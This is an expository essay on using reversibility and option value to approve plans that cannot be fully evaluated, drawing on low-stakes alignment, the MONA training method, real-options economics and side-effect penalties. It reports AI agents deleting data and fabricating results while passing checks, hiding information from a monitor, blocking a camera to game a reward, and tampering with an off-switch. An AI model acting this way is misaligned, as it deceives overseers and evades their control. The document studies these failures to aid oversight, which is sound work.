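# Reversibility and preserved options as grounds for approving plans that cannot be fully evaluated

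## Approving a plan before its results can be known

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects of an action. It matters most to people who must approve or refuse a plan before anyone can tell whether it is good. They can favour plans that proceed in stages, leave later choices open, and allow the people responsible to back out. This approach is familiar from investment and environmental policy, where a dam or a mine can permanently rule out the alternatives. It is now also relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools over many steps. People who delegate a task to an agent remain responsible for whether its choices serve their goals, but *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) points out that the volume and complexity of its activity can exceed what they can follow.

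Here, the overseer is the person, institution or system that must approve, refuse or change a plan, and the proposer is the AI system or person that puts the plan forward. The review period is the time the overseer has before a decision is due. Reversibility is a matter of degree and covers how fully and how fast someone can undo a step, how much money and effort that takes, and who can do it. Option value is the gain from being able to decide later instead of now, which one can calculate given probabilities and payoffs. A stage is a part of a plan that the overseer approves and the proposer carries out separately from the rest. A gate is the decision between two stages to continue, change or stop.

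### Checkable now, later or never

The overseer can check some plans within the review period. If a software patch either passes a thorough test or fails it, the overseer should run the test. Reversibility is then useful only in case the test is flawed, but that protection is worth having. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes two agent runs that passed their outcome check and were counted as solved. In one, the agent had deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space; in the other, it had fabricated a result instead of computing it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, concludes that a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as tasks get longer. So fewer plans can be checked within the review period than their test results suggest.

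Other plans, such as a new school curriculum or most large infrastructure, can be judged only later. Reversibility is most useful for these plans because the overseer can approve them provisionally and judge them once the evidence arrives. This requires that the overseer be able to interpret the evidence and that undoing the plan still be feasible by then. If a plan can be reversed for only one year but its results are due in year three, its reversibility does not help the overseer respond to those results.

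Some plans can never be evaluated, even in hindsight. There may be no way to know what would have happened otherwise, the effects may be too thinly spread to trace, or the plan may change the standard by which people would judge it. Being able to reverse such a plan is useful only if something prompts the overseer to do so, and an overseer who never gets evidence has no better reason to reverse it in one year than in another. Worse, the plan can pass one review gate after another because reviewers never have anything to object to, and the gates may make everyone feel safer than they are. Keeping the plan reversible could allow time to develop better methods of evaluation that would make the plan checkable later. That seems a sensible bet in some fields, though it depends on methods that do not exist yet.

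### An invented example: the electricity operator

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. An AI system proposes that a regional electricity operator replace the software that controls its network and retrain its staff to use the replacement. The proposal is detailed, and the overseer, who has six weeks to decide whether to approve it, can find no error in it. But the overseer can't know whether the change was a good one until five years later, when staff are used to the new system and the network has been through storms and equipment failures.

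This is a checkable-later plan whose reversibility changes over time. In the first months, the operator's engineers could probably switch back to the old software. After some years, the people who knew that software may have left or forgotten it, and switching back might require the supplier's help. Who can undo the plan, and how much effort that would take, could change even if the plan's text stayed the same.

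### Why the ability to undo can replace foresight

An overseer needs foresight when a plan can't be undone, because the loss from a wrong approval is whatever the plan destroys. If the overseer can undo the plan, the loss is whatever is spent or lost in undoing it, including anything that can't be recovered. The overseer can then approve the plan without predicting whether it will succeed, given an upper limit on that loss and some confidence in recognising failure when it comes. Both are usually easier to get than a forecast, though both take effort.

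Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this idea precise in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. If an AI system behaves badly in such a situation, its developers can retrain it on what it did and correct its behaviour before anything irreversible happens. They need a good way to score decisions, but they do not need to anticipate every tricky one.

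The formal version has three quantities. Let T be the number of decisions the system makes. Let ρ (rho) be a bound on how much any single decision can matter, measured as a difference in expected utility and assuming good decisions from then on. Let k be the latency, the number of time steps between collecting data and deploying a system retrained on it. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of a well-aligned system's by no more than the order of

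ρ · k · √T

The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. The permitted shortfall grows with √T, so four times as many decisions only double it, and the permitted shortfall per decision halves. Christiano's argument that ordinary training can meet this goal is partly heuristic. The bound is a known result for convex loss functions, but the loss functions of neural networks are not convex, and he argues only that a similar result is plausible for them.

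The electricity plan, as proposed, is far from low stakes. It involves one large decision, so errors can't average out over many decisions, and corrective evidence takes five years to arrive. Splitting the plan into stages would help with both problems, since each decision would matter less and some evidence would come sooner. How much it would help depends on whether early evidence predicts the final result. Christiano concedes a version of this point, that the better decision may depend on facts for which feedback takes years. In that case he would accept a weaker guarantee, that the system does as well as an aligned one in subjective expectation.

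He also gives a warning that applies to plans that can never be checked. In a world with so many safeguards that every big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, each decision is low-stakes. He argues that things can still go badly wrong if people cannot understand what the AI is doing, because the situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Small steps therefore protect overseers only if they can tell afterwards whether a step was good or bad.

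### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well an algorithm can do while it is still learning, mostly leaves out mistakes that cannot be corrected. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes them. The agent cannot try both and has no evidence to reason from, so no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome.

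Researchers usually avoid this problem by making assumptions that rule it out. Some let the agent restart periodically, and others assume that it can always get from any state to any other. A less obvious assumption is built into some scoring methods, which compare the agent with an ideal policy only from the agent's current state. Under these methods, an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success from then on, because every action available there is equally bad. An overseer of the electricity plan could make the same error in year five by asking only whether the operator is now making the best of the system it has.

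Plaut and colleagues add a mentor instead. At each step the agent may ask what the mentor would do in the present situation. They measure regret, which is the total reward the mentor would have collected minus the total the agent did collect. Both start from the same place, so a fatal first step counts in full. The agent has no prior knowledge, gets no restarts, and in a realistic world never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it needs a way to apply advice from one situation to another. The key assumption that allows this, local generalization, is that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, using it in another loses at most a constant times the distance between the two.

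The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background. It takes the action the algorithm suggests if the mentor has already endorsed that action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally in familiar situations so that the algorithm keeps learning. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time, so the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often.

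The agent must be able to learn from the help it receives. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied the narrower aim of avoiding catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. They proved that, in general, an algorithm either queries the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly avoid it. Their positive results also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn under standard conditions.

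Even then the guarantee is weak in practice, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an agent taking a million steps would ask about 32,000 questions if n = 1. If n = 10, it would ask about 530,000, or on more than half of all steps. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has.

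The safety depends on a mentor who already knows what to do, or at least does well enough to be worth imitating, which is awkward for an overseer who may not have one. Asking for help replaces trial and error with the mentor's knowledge. The overseer of the electricity plan has something like a mentor if another operator has already been through the same replacement. If no one has, the theory offers no substitute, and the overseer should avoid irreversible steps.

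### Approval by foresight

The main alternative is to approve a plan by predicting its results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method based on this approach, developed at Google DeepMind and called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. It is aimed mainly at hacks that take several steps, because an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one.

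Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, pushes it to choose the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

chosen action = the action that maximises (immediate reward + approval)

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, made without looking at what the action led to. The agent can still end up following long plans, but training reinforces only the steps whose usefulness the overseer can see. The agent has no incentive to set up a trick that would lead to reward three steps later, because rewards from later steps do not count toward the current one. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

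Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments.

- A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests covered their correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score was high and its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA the measured score was lower and the code was better.
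- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the rewritten text. By construction, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training the model smuggled it past a monitor through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not change.
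- In Camera Dropbox, a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for a double reward. One-step agents with good approval pushed in one.

These are toy settings built to contain a hack, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would matter. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes rather than foresight. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scored its decision, and the hacking came back.

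Approving a plan because it can be reversed relies on judging its results after they arrive, which MONA rules out. If the new control software also produces the outage statistics, the electricity overseer's verdict in year five is open to the same kind of corruption. But an overseer who relies on foresight alone will reject good plans they cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. An overseer who can take a move back might allow it for a while to see how it turns out.

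The larger problem is that the overseer lacks foresight. Approval need not be perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to it in Camera Dropbox, they could still find an optimisation horizon that gave good behaviour without hacking. However, noisier approval required a longer horizon, and hacking appears at long horizons. Approval from a learned model is a harder test. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the released data that ordinary training ended in hacking 91.5% of the time, compared with 0.0% for MONA with perfect approval. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a trained classifier. The best run with a classifier showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original work used about a million, so undertraining may explain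 much of the gap.

The proposer may not be able to supply the missing foresight either. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents with access to a simulator of their environment rarely used it. Those that did often generated a single future or overrode the simulation with their own overconfident reasoning. Newer agents may do better. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could get foresight by commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market, but the overseer would then have to trust the people who answer. In the electricity case, those people would have the same six weeks.

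## How much it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists have tried since the 1970s to calculate the value of delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, considered whether to preserve or develop land when development is permanent and the value of the undeveloped land is uncertain. If the planner will learn more over time, simply comparing the expected benefits of the two options makes development look better than it is, because the comparison ignores the chance to decide later with better information.

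The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, restates the argument with a forest that could become farmland. The benefits of farming are known, but the planner will only learn later whether the forest's value is high or low. A planner who waits can keep the forest if its value is high and clear it if its value is low. Clearing the forest today therefore has to be worth more than waiting, which is a higher bar than being worth more than permanent preservation. Promising to preserve the forest forever would also be a mistake if farmland is worth more than a low-value forest, because the planner could no longer clear it.

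McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, extended this reasoning to business investment. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can build the canal later, but it can't get the ecology back after building, so it should wait until the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. In the 1986 version, they report that under reasonable assumptions it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought the approach to a wide audience. Economists call it real options, by analogy with a financial call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

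### The widget factory

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for 800. The factory will make one widget a year forever at no running cost, and the firm can't get its money back once it has built. Widgets sell for 100 this year. Next year the price will change to either 150 or 50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year, so 110 next year is worth 100 today.

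At that rate, receiving 100 every year from next year onwards is worth 100 ÷ 0.10 = 1,000 today. The average of next year's two possible prices is 100, so building now is worth

100 + 1,000 − 800 = 300

This is the net present value, which is today's value of everything the firm expects to receive minus what it spends. The rule in business textbooks is to go ahead if this value is positive.

Suppose the firm waits a year instead. If the price rises to 150, the factory will be worth 150 + 1,500 = 1,650, and the firm gains 850 by building it. If the price falls to 50, the factory will be worth only 550, so the firm doesn't build and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

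(0.5 × 850 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 1.10 = 386

The firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average. The flexibility to decide next year is worth 386 − 300 = 86.

It is easy to see where the 86 comes from. By waiting, the firm gives up this year's sale of 100, but it also keeps its 800 for another year, which is worth about 73. Waiting therefore costs about 27. In return the firm avoids building a factory that would lose 250 if the price fell. A half chance of avoiding that loss, discounted by a year, is worth about 114. Subtracting the cost of waiting leaves 86. (These figures are rounded, so some sums are out by one.)

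The advantage of waiting doesn't depend on the firm disliking risk. Pindyck supposes that the firm could protect itself from the price change by selling widgets in advance at a fixed price. Even then, building now would be worth 300 and waiting would be better. The same is true for an overseer who insures against a plan's failure, because insurance spreads the loss but doesn't let the overseer avoid approving a bad plan.

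Waiting isn't always better, and the answer depends on how much the firm stands to lose. If the factory cost 600, building now would be worth 500 and waiting about 477. A low price would then mean a loss of only 50, so avoiding it isn't worth a year's delay. For a cost I between 550 and 1,650, the general comparison is

1,100 − I for building now, against 0.5 × (1,650 − I) ÷ 1.10 for waiting

Building at once and waiting are worth the same when I is about 642, so the firm should build at once if I is lower and wait if it is higher. At 642 the factory is worth about 1.7 times what it costs, so even in this simple case an irreversible investment must be worth substantially more than its cost to justify building at once.

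Pindyck also varies the probability that the price will rise. With the cost back at 800, the net present value is positive whenever that probability exceeds 20%, but waiting is better until it reaches 88%. A firm that followed the textbook rule would build too early across most of the range. At these payoffs, an overseer who can't estimate a plan's chances precisely can still make the right decision, because waiting is better whether the chance of success is 40% or 70%.

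### Separating the value of learning from the cost of delay

The comparison so far mixes two effects of waiting, since the firm both acts later and knows more when it acts. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates them by calculating the present value of four strategies. The table applies his definitions to the factory.

| Strategy | What the firm can do | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Build this year | 300 |
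| Never | Refuse permanently | 0 |
| Postpone without learning | Build next year, knowing only what it knows today | 273 |
| Postpone with learning | See the new price, then decide whether to build | 386 |

The 273 is the 300 from building, received a year later: 300 ÷ 1.10. Three quantities follow from the table:

- Net present value = now − never = 300
- Simple option value = postpone without learning − never = 273
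- Quasi-option value = postpone with learning − postpone without learning = 114

Simple option value is what it is worth to be able to carry out the plan next year even if nothing new comes to light. Quasi-option value is the further gain from learning something before that later decision. Traeger proves that a decision-maker should commit now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

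For the factory, the left-hand side is 300 and the right-hand side is 386, so the firm should wait. An overseer who counted only the value of learning, which is 114, would compare it with 300 and build now. That would be a mistake, because if the firm waits, it can still build next year and get most of the 300.

The option value that Dixit and Pindyck use is the 86 calculated earlier. In Traeger's notation, it is the value of the best strategy when postponing with learning is possible, minus the value of the best strategy when the only choice is now or never:

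max(300, 386) − max(300, 0) = 86

Quasi-option value leaves out the cost of waiting, while the Dixit-Pindyck value subtracts it. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) argued that the two were equivalent. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2003) found a flaw in Fisher's proof and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into a value of learning and a value of postponement. For the factory, the value of learning is 114 and the value of postponement is −27. Under Traeger's definitions, the two option values can still coincide, for example when a project has an expected value of zero whether it goes ahead now or later, because delay then costs nothing and all of the gain comes from learning.

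The distinction affects how much an overseer should pay for information. Suppose a market study would reveal next year's price, but only after a year. A firm that could otherwise build at once should pay at most 86 for the study, because building at once is worth 300. If a regulator makes the firm wait a year with or without the study, building without it is worth only 273, and the study is worth up to 114.

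There is some disagreement over which measure to use. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) argues that quasi-option value on its own gives "bad advice exactly when advice is needed most", partly because it ignores what a plan would earn right away. If widgets sold for 200 this year and next year's prospects stayed the same, building now would be worth 400 and the firm should do it. The Dixit-Pindyck value would fall to zero, but quasi-option value would still be 114. Traeger accepts that the Dixit-Pindyck value is a simpler decision rule, but thinks the separate quantities are more useful for understanding the trade-off. For an overseer of plans that are difficult to evaluate, keeping them separate seems worthwhile, because learning is the part most likely to be missing.

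Overseers should also check what a proposer means by these terms. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the better of immediate development and permanent preservation. By that definition, the factory's value would be 86 rather than Traeger's 114. The chapter also warns against adding quasi-option value, which measures how much better an overseer does by taking later decisions into account, to a plan's total benefits. If the proposer has already counted the chance to stop or change course when estimating the plan's expected value, adding a value for "flexibility" counts the same gain twice.

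### When waiting is worth something

The firm gains from waiting because the factory is hard to reverse, the firm can delay building it, and the firm learns something relevant in the meantime. If any one of these conditions were missing, the firm would not gain from waiting.

McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would have no value if the firm could always recover its investment. In the factory example, suppose a buyer promises to buy the factory for the full 800 once next year's price is known. The firm can build now, sell a widget for 100, and sell the factory if the price falls. This is worth about 414, compared with 386 for waiting. Building now is better as long as the recovery cost, meaning everything the firm loses or spends in undoing the step, is less than 60. An overseer can therefore keep a choice open by approving a plan that can be undone with little loss, and this may be better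 than delaying the plan because it produces benefits in the meantime.

The firm must also be able to wait. If it had to build today or never, the textbook rule would be correct and it should build. Pindyck's examples of such a choice are a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm, and a patent or mineral lease about to expire. The longer the firm can wait and the less it loses by waiting, the more irreversibility should affect its decision. Some good plans lose much of their value if they are delayed, so an overseer can't assume that the same opportunity will be there next year.

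Fisher states that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker is assumed to learn about future returns by waiting. This learning condition is easy to overlook because waiting feels prudent even when nobody learns anything. The information must also be able to change the decision. If next year's price were going to be either 110 or 90, the firm would build in both cases, so it would gain nothing by seeing the price first and should build now.

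If no one will ever be able to evaluate a plan, the overseer will know no more next year than today. Postponing with learning is then worth exactly the same as postponing without it, so quasi-option value is zero. For the factory, that means comparing 300 for building now with 273 for building next year, or 248 for the year after. Each time the overseer sends such a plan back for another year of consideration, the delay makes a good plan less valuable and makes a bad one no easier to recognise.

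That doesn't justify approving plans that can't be checked. The overseer still has to decide from the available evidence whether the plan is worth having, and may refuse it if the estimates aren't trustworthy. But the overseer should base the refusal on those doubts, and calling it a postponement hides them.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay can also be better without any learning, if the action itself will become more beneficial. For instance, if the factory's cost were going to fall below 770 next year, the firm should wait even if it learned nothing about prices. A plan to install expensive equipment might likewise improve as the equipment becomes cheaper. The proposer should then be able to identify what will improve and roughly when.

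The firm learns the widget price whether or not it builds, but many plans lack this advantage. In the invented electricity case, the overseer needs to know how the new control software copes with storms and whether staff can work with it. Leaving the software uninstalled for a year would provide almost no evidence on either question, and the five years needed to judge the change would start a year later. Delay would help if another operator were already using the software, or if the operator spent the year testing it on a small part of the network. Otherwise the overseer has to start something in order to learn, so the useful flexibility is the ability to switch back. Early results would probably still be an imperfect guide.

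The simple models also assume an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann found in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some of his conclusions need to change when the decision-maker can choose how much to develop. An overseer who could approve the new software for a tenth of the network should compare that smaller plan with the others, rather than assume that the results for a single factory apply to it.

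### Valuing a choice without a financial market

Finance has precise methods for valuing options, though they may not suit every plan with an uncertain result. Pindyck uses them to find the 386 a second time. He imagines an investor who owns the opportunity to build the factory and has also sold 8.5 widgets short, which means borrowing and selling them now and buying them back later. If the price rises to 150, the opportunity is worth 850 and buying back the widgets costs 1,275. If the price falls to 50, the opportunity is worth nothing and buying them back costs 425. Either way, the investor ends up with −425.

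This combination carries no risk, so it must earn the riskless return, which here is 10%. Otherwise investors could profit without taking any risk or investing any of their own money. If F is today's value of the opportunity, the combination is worth F − 850 today. Holding the short position for the year costs 85, so the investor's total return is 340 − F. Setting that equal to 10% of F − 850 gives F = 386.

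The calculation works only if investors can trade widgets or another asset whose price moves exactly with theirs. Pindyck expects this to hold for most commodities but says it may fail for a new product unrelated to existing ones. Most of the plans considered here lack such an asset. No one trades a share whose price follows the success of an electricity operator's retraining programme or a school curriculum, so an investor can't construct the riskless combination.

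An overseer also lacks a reliable measure of volatility, which is how much the value of a plan varies from year to year. This matters a great deal when uncertainty continues indefinitely instead of ending after a year. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the value of a project drifts up and down at random, and the firm should invest when that value reaches

I × β ÷ (β − 1)

where I is the cost. The number β (beta) depends on the interest rate r, the volatility σ (sigma), and the income the firm gives up each year by waiting, as a share of the project's value. When that share equals the interest rate,

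β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r ÷ σ²)

With both rates at 4%, as Pindyck assumes, a volatility of 20% a year gives β = 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. A volatility of 10% lowers the threshold to about 1.4 times the cost, and 30% raises it to about 2.8 times. A company can estimate volatility from past prices if its product is copper or oil. A plan that an operator will carry out once has no such history, so an overseer can't directly apply the rule "wait until benefits are twice the cost", but it illustrates how large the margin can be.

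The overseer can value flexibility without option pricing. The first calculation for the factory specified what the firm would do under each strategy, then used only probabilities, payoffs and a discount rate to find the strategy with the highest expected value. Pindyck identifies this as essentially dynamic programming. It doesn't require a traded asset because it compares strategies on the overseer's own assumptions, rather than estimating what investors would pay for the opportunity.

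Those assumptions are a weakness. Pindyck acknowledges that without a suitable traded asset, no theory gives the correct discount rate unless one makes restrictive assumptions about people's preferences. The choice of rate can reverse the decision. At 5% a year instead of 10%, building the factory now would be worth 1,300 and waiting about 1,238, because even a price of 50 would eventually repay the cost. The overseer should therefore repeat the comparison with different rates and probabilities to see where the best strategy changes. If it stays the same across every plausible assumption, the missing market price doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the overseer knows which assumption to investigate.

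Economists have made few estimates of these values outside finance, so their size in practice is uncertain. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. It also describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. They estimated how much compensation respondents would need to commit to an improvement immediately rather than learn about it for another year. The amount was more than 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement on average. The sample was small, and a survey answer is weaker evidence than a decision with real money, but the contrast between the two studies suggests that an overseer shouldn't assume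 flexibility is always worth a lot. Mistakes about a plan's basic costs and benefits may matter more.

For the electricity plan, the overseer could compare four strategies: approve the replacement outright, refuse it, wait a year, or approve it while paying to keep the old software working and some staff trained to use it. This would require rough estimates of the chance that the new system fails, the benefits lost each year by waiting, and the cost of keeping the old system available. The overseer would also need to estimate what it would take to switch back in each of the first three years, which is likely to be the hardest part.

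## Measuring reversibility by what can still be reached

An overseer has to decide what counts as having switched back before estimating what it would take. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers who train AI agents proposed several formal answers. They were trying to prevent side effects, which are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require and its designers don't want. For example, a designer who rewards a factory robot for assembling widgets may forget to penalise it for breaking the conveyor belt.

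*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from much the same premise as Christiano's low-stakes argument, that designers can correct a reward once they see what went wrong, but only if the agent hasn't already made the right goal impossible to achieve.

The answers rely on reachability, which is whether, and how easily, someone can still bring about a given state of the world from the present one. Most of them turn it into a penalty on the agent's reward:

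total reward = task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The number β (beta) sets how heavily the deviation counts. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer a penalty to an outright ban on irreversible actions because some tasks need them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but an agent crossing a room still avoids a vase in its path because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the few seconds saved.

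### Counting the states that remain

Let N be the number of steps an agent needs to get from state x to state y, and let γ (gamma) be a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is then

R(x; y) = the expected value of γ^N, if the agent tries to reach y as well as it can

If y is ten steps away and γ is 0.99, the reachability R is about 0.90. If the agent can never reach y, R is 0. When γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y.

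The plainest measure of irreversibility is how hard it is to get back to the baseline, which for now is the starting state:

unreachability = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, covers every state instead of just one:

relative reachability = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Despite its name, a higher score is worse, because the score is the average loss of reachable states.

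Suppose an agent in state A can reach A, B, C and D. From B it can still reach all four. From C it can reach only C and D, and from D only D. With γ = 1, the scores for moving away from A are as follows.

| Move | States still reachable | Unreachability of A | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 |
| A to C | C, D | 1 | 0.5 |
| A to D | D | 1 | 0.75 |

Moving to D loses three of the four states, which gives a score of 0.75. Unreachability is already at its maximum of 1 for the move to C, so it can't be higher for the move to D. For the same reason, breaking one vase and breaking a hundred get the same unreachability score. An agent that has to break one vase would then have no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

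Discounting adds a small penalty for moves that take time to undo. Suppose γ is 0.9, every other state is one step from A, and the agent must go back through A to get from B to C or D. Moving to B then scores about 0.07 instead of 0, and moving to D scores 0.70.

Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a gridworld, a simulated world of squares, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can push it back later. But the agent is then on the other side of the box, so even this route makes the exact starting state unreachable. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the short route and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. An overseer who insists on restoring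 everything exactly could make the same mistake, because almost every plan fails that test, whether it does a little damage or a lot.

### Counting goals instead of states

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), asks how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares taking the action with doing nothing:

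penalty = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The scale is usually the sum of the Q_i for doing nothing, which makes λ comparable across settings. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue anything else. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the agent's net reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

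If there is one auxiliary goal for each state, the method closely resembles relative reachability, except that it counts gains as well as losses. Suppose moving to D also lets the agent reach a fifth state, E, which it couldn't reach from A. Relative reachability is then 3/5, or 0.6. Counting the gain makes it 4/5, or 0.8.

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gaining options as well as losing them, because it might otherwise try to avoid being shut down. If the designers would switch the agent off when it does nothing, then hiding from them leaves it able to achieve more than it otherwise could. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this, so it matters a good deal whose options the measure counts. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

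Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be chosen at random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect in their tests. They infer that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others. This is encouraging for an overseer who doesn't know what people will want from the electricity network in ten years, though results from a gridworld with a few dozen states are weak evidence about electricity networks.

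### Choosing what to compare with

All of these penalties need a baseline, and each of the usual choices gives the agent some bad incentive.

The obvious baseline is the starting state. It works if only the agent's actions change anything. Otherwise the agent has a reason to stop changes that other people are making. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached. Agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty measured from the starting state took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

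Researchers can instead use an inaction baseline, which compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This removes the agent's reason to interfere with the customer's meal, because the meal would have happened anyway. But it can lead the agent to undo the benefits of its own task. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact deviates from the baseline, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it. Agents with discounted penalties collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

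Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty applies to each effect once, when the agent acts, so the agent gains nothing by reversing the effect later. Agents with this baseline left both the sushi and the rescued vase alone.

The stepwise baseline has its own problems. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. The driver is then not penalized for spilling coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. The baseline also removes the incentive to clean up. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door,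 whether or not it then closes the door. They conclude that no existing baseline lets an agent reverse what it did along the way while stopping it from reversing the results it was asked for. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also note that reversing an old change may cause severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it.

The choice of baseline also affects what "reversible" means for the electricity plan. If the baseline is the starting state, the operator looks worse every time an engineer who knew the old software retires, even if that engineer would have retired anyway. If the baseline is inaction, making the network more reliable counts as a deviation. A stepwise baseline compares each month's work with stopping work that month, but stopping could leave a half-finished migration that is more dangerous than either the old system or the new one.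 I am inclined to compare the plan with a realistic alternative, such as maintaining the old software properly, but someone has to describe that alternative in detail.

### What the tests found

Turner and colleagues compared the design choices in five gridworlds. An agent passed if it behaved as well as the setting allowed. The tests were whether it avoided wedging a crate in a corner, avoided bumping into a person, left its off-switch alone, left a rescued vase safe, and let a moving pallet pass.

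| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
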